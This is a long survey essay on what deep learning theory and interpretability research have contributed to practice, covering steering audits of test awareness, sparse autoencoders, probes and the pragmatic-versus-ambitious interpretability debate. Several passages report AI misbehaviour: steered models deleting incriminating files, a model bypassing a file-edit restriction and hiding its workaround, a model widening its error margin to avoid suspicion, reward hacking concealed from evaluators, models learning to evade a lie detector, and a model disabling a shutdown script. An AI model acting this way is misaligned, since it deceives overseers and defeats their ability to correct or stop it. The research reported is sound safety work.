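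Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the experiment that followed. Researchers chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, including one that responds to fake or suspicious content. The researchers subtracted one direction at a time, at every token.

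Subtracting each direction made the model mention testing less often. The model still took no misaligned actions with some directions subtracted, but it took them in 1–5% of scenarios with most of the others, and in 8–9% with the most effective one. In one scenario, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files, while the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted them. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, and the model took no misaligned actions.

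The control is good evidence that something in those directions helped prevent misaligned behaviour. It doesn't show that the model's true rate of misalignment was 8%, although people often describe the audit that way. The figure is the highest of 14, and the researchers had tuned the strength to get large effects without garbling the text. With only 100 scenarios, the result is also consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 16%.

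The directions may also represent something besides test awareness, such as ethical caution, and subtracting that would cause bad behaviour regardless of test awareness. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, since in the file-deletion example the model skipped the deliberation that usually comes before such an act. Anthropic raised both possibilities and thought the first was unlikely, because the prompts and features had no obvious connection to good or bad behaviour.

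Steering had less effect in other tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even in situations where it could not have recognised a test. Sonnet 4.5 was probably better behaved than Sonnet 4, but not as well behaved as its perfect score suggested.

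Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models and found smaller effects. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering Claude Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less often but hardly changed its misalignment. This may be because Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic found that steering Claude Mythos Preview modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

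The audit helped engineers by finding a fault in a test. The transcripts showed that the model often mentioned being tested, but they could not show whether this affected what it did.

Steering is fairly imprecise, because a direction's label doesn't reliably predict its effect. Mythos Preview had a feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting it made the model less likely to search for passwords it wasn't supposed to use, but so did adding a moderate amount, because the model then refused the task as unsafe.

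### Sparse autoencoders as a large bet

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation based on experiments with very small networks. A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

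A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that takes in a vector of activations x and rewrites it in two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f lists how strongly each feature is active, and it is much longer than x, often by a factor of ten or more. Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active features. The usual loss is

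‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or with 5 of the third, for a total of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

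Barez and colleagues trace the idea to sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

Researchers hoped that SAEs would produce a readable dictionary of everything a model represents, which they could use to check the model for deception, steer it precisely or delete its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Companies invested heavily in SAEs. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs, and training them took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they covered.

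The dictionaries were incomplete. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computation. The more practical question was whether SAEs did anything better than simpler methods.

**Probing.** In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary methods on 113 data sets. They chose hard conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, in which a dictionary of meaningful features ought to help. SAE probes sometimes did better, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. At Google DeepMind, ordinary linear probes handled unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompt better than SAE probes did, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and the team cut back its work on SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability researchers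 had reported a more favourable result on their Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. They found that classifiers using SAE features could compete with ones using raw activations on prompts about biological weapons.

On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who created the benchmark, tried to steer two Gemma models into including a given concept in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, steering with the difference between two sets of activations scored 0.24, and steering with SAE features scored 0.17. Dana Arad and colleagues later doubled or tripled the SAE scores by choosing features for their effect on the output instead of for the inputs that activate them. This made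 SAEs competitive with some trained methods, so part of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong features.

**Unlearning.** In 2024 Eoin Farrell and colleagues suppressed SAE features to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. This worked, but it damaged the model's other abilities at least as much as an existing method did. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues got better results by using learned features to edit the model's weights, which removed concepts more selectively than competing methods did.

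A plausible reason simple methods do well on these tasks is that a probe can use all the information in the activations, whereas an SAE is a general-purpose tool that loses some of it. But to train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of what they are looking for, so they can't train one for something they haven't thought of.

In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model recognises the person or place in a question. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions it could answer, or invent facts about people who didn't exist. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They compared SAE features before and after this training, and found that the one that mattered most represented a toxic character of the sort found in fiction.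 Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

The best-known success is a contest that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three found out, using SAEs, cleverly written prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. The successful teams also had the training data, so we can't attribute their success to SAEs alone.

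Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview is similarly ambiguous. An early version got around a restriction on which files it could edit, then made its workaround delete itself. It gave a technically plausible reason in a comment, but features connected with concealment were active at the time, which gave researchers information they could not get from the comment. Another time, the model accidentally found the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It had written out this reasoning, so anyone who read the transcript could have caught it. When researchers looked for the origins of such behaviour, they had trouble tying it to particular features, but searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked.

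### Using internal features during training

Changing what a model learns would be a larger prize than monitoring it afterwards. In 2025 Helena Casademunt and colleagues tried this on the problem Wang's team had studied, in which training on insecure computer code makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, then removed them throughout training:

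x_new = x − (x · v)v

where v has length 1. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). The model can't use the removed direction to lower its loss, so it has to learn the task in some other way. After training, the researchers switched the removal off. The model gave about a tenth as many malicious answers as one trained normally, and was no worse at the task itself.

Runjin Chen and colleagues added the direction for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, to a model's activations during training and stopped adding it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, training shifted the weights less towards it. This limited the change in the model's character and harmed its general ability less than subtracting the direction after training.

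A method that needs no access to activations can have a similar effect. Daniel Tan and colleagues, also in 2025, added a sentence requesting the bad trait to the training prompts, then left that sentence out when they used the model. The model mostly did not show the trait. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has adopted a version of it in training Claude. Anyone who proposes controlling training through internal directions therefore has to show that doing so works better than adding a sentence to the prompt.

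Activations can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in 2026 that they had used probes for factual accuracy to score the corrections that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model made to its own claims. The resulting system was 58% less likely to make things up than the original model and did as well on standard tests. Scoring with a probe is much cheaper than having a stronger model look up every claim.

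Training with a probe risks teaching the model to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this in 2025 by using a lie detector to help label training examples. In some runs the model learned to evade the detector and went on deceiving in more than 85% of cases. The model became honest when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when training kept the model close to its starting point. Goodfire's team reduced the risk by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not alter the activations the probes read.

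### Access to activations and understanding of them

Most of the savings described here required access to activations but very little understanding of how the model works. A company can train a misuse probe on labelled conversations without knowing what the probe's direction represents or how the model computes it. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and test programs. It found one about as good as their own preferred design (2.5% error against 2.6%).

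The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed more understanding. The researchers had to suspect that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, find directions that might represent that recognition, and rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect. Casademunt's team similarly had to interpret directions before deciding which to remove. Neither team needed to know the mechanism in as much detail as is known for induction heads.

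All these methods depend on the general finding that networks represent many concepts as directions. If a concept were encoded in the activations in a more complicated way, no weighted sum could detect it and no single vector could suppress it. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2013, when they showed that the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Later probing studies showed how widely the finding applies.

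There is a good case that early probing research produced an indirect return, since the people who looked for grammar in activations weren't planning to screen requests about weapons. Anthropic says that its probes build on its interpretability research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio. But engineers could also have got the same tool from applied work. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues, who wanted accurate classifiers, trained what were essentially linear probes on the activations of an existing image network. These simple classifiers matched or beat specialised systems on many recognition tasks.

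## Theory that has not changed practice, and its defence

People cite μP, diffusion models and probes because they worked. Plenty of other theory on neural networks, including some of the field's most admired results, has not changed how engineers build networks. Any estimate of the returns from theory has to count this work too.

### Bounds on a network's error

A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Learning theorists spent decades trying to guarantee this in advance. The simplest guarantee starts with one classifier, chosen without looking at the data. If you try it on n random examples, the chance that its error there is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks one classifier out of a large number M, and it may pick one that was merely lucky on the training examples. The chance that at least one of the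 M is that misleading is at most M × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a choice among a million classifiers, with 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.013, so the true error is at most 1.3 percentage points above the training error. For a network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each, M is 2 to the power of 52.8 million and the last term is about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the theorem gives no useful limit on this network's error.

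Theorists have subtler ways to measure a class of classifiers than counting its members. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Benjamin Recht and colleagues ruled out most of these as well. They trained a network of that size on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, after replacing every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. The network learned all 50,000 labels but did no better than chance on new images. When they trained it on the true labels with the same settings, it classified about 86% of new images correctly.

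The two runs had the same architecture, images and training procedure, and both ended with a training error of zero. A bound on test error that depends only on those things is the same for both runs. It must be at least 90% to cover the first run, so it can't guarantee the 14% error of the second. Rademacher complexity, a popular measure, essentially measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and here it was close to its maximum.

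Better bounds take into account the particular solution that training found. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy guaranteed an error below about 16% for a small network on a simplified digit-recognition task, where the actual error was about 3%. This was progress in mathematics, but an engineer can get a simpler and more useful bound by setting aside 10,000 examples and testing the network on them. Because those examples weren't used to choose the network, M is 1, and the formula above puts the true error at most 1.2 points above the measured one.

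Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, gave other reasons in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015). A typical guarantee promises a result close to the best in some class, which is worth little if the whole class is poor. A spell-checker catches certain errors every time and a human editor may miss them, but most writers would still prefer the editor. Many guarantees also concern the worst possible data, which may never occur. Lipton nevertheless defended theory, pointing out that theorists understand linear regression, logistic regression and k-means clustering well, and that these are arguably the most valuable methods in machine learning.

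### The error in Adam's proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that, on convex losses, its average results approach those of the best fixed weights. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof and showed that the theorem was false.

Adam divides each gradient g by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients:

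v_new = β v_old + (1 − β) g²

The counterexample has a single weight, which must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient is 3 on every third step and −1 on the two steps in between. The gradients in each cycle add up to 1, so the weight ought to go down to −1. Suppose β is 0.1, and ignore Adam's other running average, of the gradients themselves. The large gradient raises v to about 8.2, so the weight moves down by only 3/√8.2 ≈ 1.05 times the learning rate. On the next two steps, v falls to 1.7 and then 1.1, and the small gradients move the weight up by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. The weight therefore rises over each cycle until it reaches 1, the worst possible value.

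Kingma and Ba had in effect assumed that Adam never divides by a smaller number than before. Reddi's team made this true by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the weight then moves down by 1.05 once and up by 0.35 twice, so it falls, as it should. The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. PyTorch offers the corrected version, AMSGrad, as an option, but it is off by default and few engineers turn it on. Sylvain Gugger and Jeremy Howard, of the teaching group fast.ai, tried it on several tasks that year, and it helped with none of them.

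Engineers usually set β to something like 0.999, so v hardly changes from one step to the next and this example does no damage. Reddi's team had fixed β first and then constructed a problem on which Adam fails with that β. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem first and proved that unmodified Adam gets close to a point where the gradient is zero as long as β is near enough to 1. By then, engineers had been using Adam successfully for eight years. Simon and colleagues' list of open problems still includes why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models.

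### Batch normalisation's first explanation

Batch normalisation, one of Rahimi's examples of alchemy, came with a wrong explanation. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google published the method in 2015. For each unit, the network subtracts the mean of the unit's activations over the current batch of examples, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Before scaling and offsetting, activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. An image classifier with batch normalisation matched the original's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

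Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that a layer normally has to keep adjusting because the layers below it keep changing the distribution of its inputs. They called this internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalisation reduced it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the idea by adding random noise after each normalisation. The noise's mean and spread changed at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained nearly as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and faster than one without it. Santurkar's group suggested that batch normalisation works by smoothing the loss, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step.

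Engineers had adopted batch normalisation for its speed, and they kept using it in the same way after better explanations of it appeared. The original explanation was wrong but still useful, because it led Ioffe and Szegedy to try normalising. The better explanations led to at least one attempt to replace the method. In 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind listed what batch normalisation does for a network and found a substitute for each benefit. One of their networks matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier and trained up to 8.7 times as fast. But the field was already moving to transformers, which mostly use other kinds of normalisation.

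### The tangent kernel and data attribution

The theorems about the neural tangent kernel are correct, but they describe networks that engineers wouldn't want. The kernel compares two inputs by their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the network's output on x changes with each weight. If the gradients for x and x′ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), their dot product K is 3. Suppose the output on x is too low by 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step on x then raises the output on x by about 0.5 and the output on x′ by about 0.3.

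Because the kernel K stays fixed in an infinitely wide network, theorists can predict the network's error on new data. But such a network can't learn features, so it may need far more examples than an ordinary one. For example, a kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of 1,000³, or a billion, examples to learn a cubic function of 1,000 inputs, even if the function depends on only one unknown direction in the input space. An ordinary network can find that direction during training.

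In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and got 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about six points below the same network at finite width and much further below the best networks. Kernel methods also scale badly, because they compare every training image with every other one. That takes 2.5 billion kernel values on CIFAR-10 and would take 1.6 trillion on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images.

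One by-product, besides μP, is a better method of data attribution, which means working out which training examples were responsible for a given output. The obvious way is to remove an example and retrain, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. In 2023 Sung Min Park and colleagues at MIT published TRAK, which treats a trained network as if its output were linear in the weights, as the kernel theory does:

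1. Compute the gradient of the network's output for every training example, and for the output you want to explain.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix. This shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
3. Treat the network as a logistic regression on these short vectors. Statisticians have a formula for how much removing one example changes such a model's prediction.
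4. Repeat this with several separately trained networks and average the results.

Park's team checked the estimates by retraining networks on random parts of the data. With a handful of networks, TRAK was about as accurate as methods that need thousands. In 2024 Logan Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK to choose training data for language models, and reported that this halved the computation needed compared with standard ways of selecting data.

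This return was indirect, because the kernel theorists weren't trying to trace outputs to data. The case for crediting them is weaker because data attribution would exist without the kernel, though perhaps not in a form this accurate for the computation it takes. In the 1970s, statisticians worked out how to measure the influence of one data point. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied their formula to neural networks in 2017, a year before the tangent kernel, and researchers at Anthropic later scaled another version to a model with 52 billion parameters.

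### Dividing up algorithmic progress

Individual cases can't show what share of progress comes from theory. Several groups have measured how much more efficient training has become, using a unit called the compute-equivalent gain, and some have divided the improvement among innovations. A new method that needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same performance has a gain of 10×.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared some 230 published models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of 7 to the transformer. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where 7× is about 20% of the total.

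Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by training small transformers and swapping out one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the normalisation. Most changes saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Together with the transformer itself, the changes saved 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

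The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as their transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the amounts of computation used in 2023.

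| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total (logarithmic) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Google researchers working on machine translation |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | DeepMind's measurements |
| Smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% | Mostly engineering, with some theory |
| All of these | 3,360× | 100% | |

That is still a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000. The extrapolation is also long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train at Chinchilla's ratio, compared with about 10²² for the models of 2023. They admit that somebody might find better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have tried to tune.

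Better data may matter more than any of the smaller changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public data sets from 2019 to 2025. The latest recipe saved 3.7× and the latest data 12×. Together they saved only about 15×, going by the paper's annual rate. All the recipes were transformers, so this doesn't conflict with the result for LSTMs. Patel and Han warn that small models probably benefit most from careful filtering, and that much work on models was meant to keep very large training runs stable, which their small runs couldn't measure.

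None of the large items in these studies came from basic research on neural networks. The transformer's designers wanted better translation with less training time, and attention came from earlier work on translation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes Chinchilla as the correction of a single mistake. Data filtering mostly consists of trying a filter and testing the resulting model. Even if we credited theory with all the smaller changes, its share in the table would be 12%.

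The sorting is very uncertain, though, and some of the errors understate theory's contribution. Starting the count with LSTMs leaves out the work that led to them. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter analysed mathematically why gradients vanish in networks that read long sequences, and he and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to prevent this. Project Hindsight similarly left out earlier work when it compared each weapon with its predecessor. Both teams also tuned the learning rates of the models they compared, which is sensible but hides any benefit from μP on models too large to tune.

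The total gains are also uncertain. Patel and Han found a combined gain of 1.57× a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6× a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

### Kaplan's statement of December 2026

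Jared Kaplan, whose team published the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had generally assumed. Kaplan's claim has some outside support. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the nonprofit METR examined the company's internal data and found that its progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

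This doesn't mean theory is responsible, because "algorithmic" progress here includes anything that gets more out of the same computation. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned to predict text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss on text, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1.

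The studies that divide up the gains leave out reinforcement learning, which has a better claim to academic roots than the transformer. In 1992 Ronald Williams showed that multiplying the reward for each attempt by the gradient of that attempt's log-probability gives an estimate of how the average reward changes with a network's weights. Developers of language models still use descendants of this formula. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who laid much of the field's foundation, drew on the psychology of animal learning. But all three wanted machines that learn, so their work was use-inspired. Nobody has measured how much of the recent gain depends on it.

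### The theorists' defence

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen other theorists published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the fullest recent defence of the field. They accept much of the criticism, conceding that theory plays little part in daily practice and that networks train and generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. They partly blame academic incentives, since conference reviewers tend to reward technical difficulty and undervalue simple ideas. They want theorists to stop proving worst-case bounds and instead, like physicists, predict how typical networks will behave and test those predictions by experiment.

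They list four practical uses so far: scaling laws, the transfer of settings from small models to large ones, optimizers and data attribution. That is a short list for decades of work, and scaling laws shouldn't count because they came from measurement. The transfer of settings is the strongest of the other three.

Simon and colleagues answer the objection that capable people have failed for decades by arguing that the field is larger now, that large networks have given it new regularities to explain, and that other sciences took as long. A bigger field and slow precedents show only that success is possible. The new regularities are better evidence. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described how training hovers at the edge of instability. A year later Alex Damian and colleagues explained that the curvature of the loss stops rising there because oscillations in the weights push them towards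 flatter regions. By 2025 Cohen's group had equations that closely tracked the whole path of training in realistic networks. That is fast progress, although the equations assume that every step uses all the data, which is far too slow for large models. Simon and colleagues also name ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, which gives readers a way to test their optimism.

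Critics also say that theorists study systems too simple to be relevant to language models. Defenders reply that a theory of one part of a model can be useful without a theory of the whole. μP is a good example, although Kosson's group has cast doubt on the standard explanation of why it works.

Simon and colleagues reply to people who would rather have a theory of data that the field needs both. They concede more than they seem to, because if Patel and Han are right that data contributed about three times as much as model recipes, most of the opportunity lies in the theory of data, which is the less developed of the two. Simon and colleagues themselves say that much of classical deep learning theory relied on highly simplified models of data.

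Another complaint is that equations about weights don't describe how a model behaves, for instance whether it lies. Simon and colleagues add to their comparison with physics and biology by likening the study of behaviour to psychology, and they expect all three levels to be necessary. They hope theory will eventually give interpretability precise definitions, for example of what a feature is. This is a reasonable plan, but interpretability researchers built their probes and steering methods without such definitions.

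The last objection is that AI will understand neural networks before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in any breakthrough for some time, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves. The second answer looks weaker than it did in April, because METR's researchers think that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI helping with its own development. The third would hold even if AI discovered the theory alone, but it requires a theory that helps people find faults in large models. Anthropic's researchers relied on interpretability for that in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used no theory of training.

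## Open-ended or task-driven interpretability research

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to choose projects. Some start with a practical problem and use whatever method solves it. Others want to know how a whole network works and expect practical uses to follow. Barez and colleagues call these positions pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. In December 2025 a leading team announced that it had moved from the ambitious position to the pragmatic one, and two well-known researchers published defences of other approaches within nine days.

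### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering the learned algorithms from the weights. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it was disappointed with the progress, including its own. It now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model whose solution would count as progress towards the goal.

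The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The researchers learned more when they tried the features on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better, and they think they would have progressed much faster if they had started there. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that it is very easy to fool yourself in research, and that an objective task tied to a larger goal helps to show whether an insight is true and whether it matters.

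The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to let the shutdown happen. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

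The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but limits its time. Researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that would test what they found. If they can't find one, they drop the project or extend it once.

The value of a time limit on exploring each idea depends on how soon a good idea looks different from a bad one. Suppose a researcher has 50 weeks, and one idea in 100 is good. If she spends two weeks on each of five ideas and a good one always shows promise by then, her chance of finding one to pursue rises from 1% to about 5%, and she has 40 weeks left to pursue it. If good and bad ideas still look the same after two weeks, her chance stays at 1%, and she has wasted the eight weeks she spent on the four ideas she doesn't pursue.

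Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely, picking an interesting question, trying many things, and using an objective task mainly as a final check. In one project, the researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal, exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind uses as its opening example of pragmatic research, also started when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

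Nanda's team replies that most researchers shouldn't copy Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. That advice is reasonable, but it means the best example of pragmatic research began as exploration.

The team also holds projects on toy models to a higher standard, because the quirks of toy models may not carry over to large ones. This standard would have made it harder to justify the study of very small transformers that led to the discovery of induction heads.

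The Google DeepMind team accepts that basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that more of its total value comes from a few enormous successes. Team members disagree about how much weight to give this, but they want some of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They think too many people already choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and they want research to produce useful results within about ten years. They give no figures for how many people do each kind of work, and they admit they find it hard to tell whether the search for full understanding is overcrowded.

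### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a personal defence of the ambitious position, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a few days later. In his first argument, he compares understanding a network to debugging a program. A programmer can print one value at a time and try to guess the fault, or she can use a debugger, which shows the program's full state as it runs. With the debugger, she may discover at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks researchers need something similar for models, because an honest model and a scheming one could behave identically.

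His second argument is that understanding lasts longer than a quick fix. Future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. If developers correct a model's behaviour without knowing why the correction works, they cannot predict when it will stop working.

Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. One of his measures concerns circuits, the sets of components that produce a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can replace everything outside it with average activations and see whether the model can still do the task. In 2022 a team traced how a small language model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels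 and units.

The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because Gao's team trained special models that are easier to interpret, while the 2022 team studied an ordinary one. Gao expects the technique can be extended to existing models, but this is a guess.

Every current interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty left to measure. But researchers can't compare two methods that both score zero, so they have to use weaker tests for now. We would also expect zeros if full understanding were impossible.

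One reader of Gao's post thought that fully understanding a language model was impossible. A model has absorbed more detail about the world than any human could hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. And when researchers disable one component, others may partly take over its job, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. The reader asked how Gao's position differs from the pragmatic one if he would settle for partial understanding.

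Another reader gave a better reason to keep seeking a deeper understanding of models. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal inside the model, which developers then try to remove. The more they do this, the more likely the model is to hide the signal and keep misbehaving, as some models did when researchers used a lie detector in training. If developers understood the model more deeply, they might correct the cause instead.

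Barez and colleagues judge that pragmatic research has an effect sooner and is easier to apply to large models, while ambitious research is more robust against models that deceive. They think neither is always preferable. The robustness has mostly not been demonstrated yet, since ambitious research has produced results mainly on small models in controlled conditions.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

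In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to how Nanda's team chooses its goals. He argued that hardly anyone could have given a "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to the desired result, for the greatest breakthroughs before they happened. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo thinks that asking researchers to have the most impact within ten years steers them away from such discoveries.

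Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps, and that many people expect such steps to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Ngo then narrowed the claim. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and doubted that engineering fixes reliably help, but he didn't think everyone would die unless somebody first understood intelligence. Shah pointed out that "engineering", as they were using the word, included much of what most people call science.

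Ngo's objection about Newton is strong against the team's requirements to name a practical goal and reach it within ten years, which Newton would have failed. But it gives no reason to do without tests of whether a theory is right, because Newton would have passed them. A proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that might turn out false, and his theory made many, including that the Earth bulges at the equator.

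It also depends on two of the most successful scientists in history. Many of their contemporaries were just as curious, but their work produced no important results.

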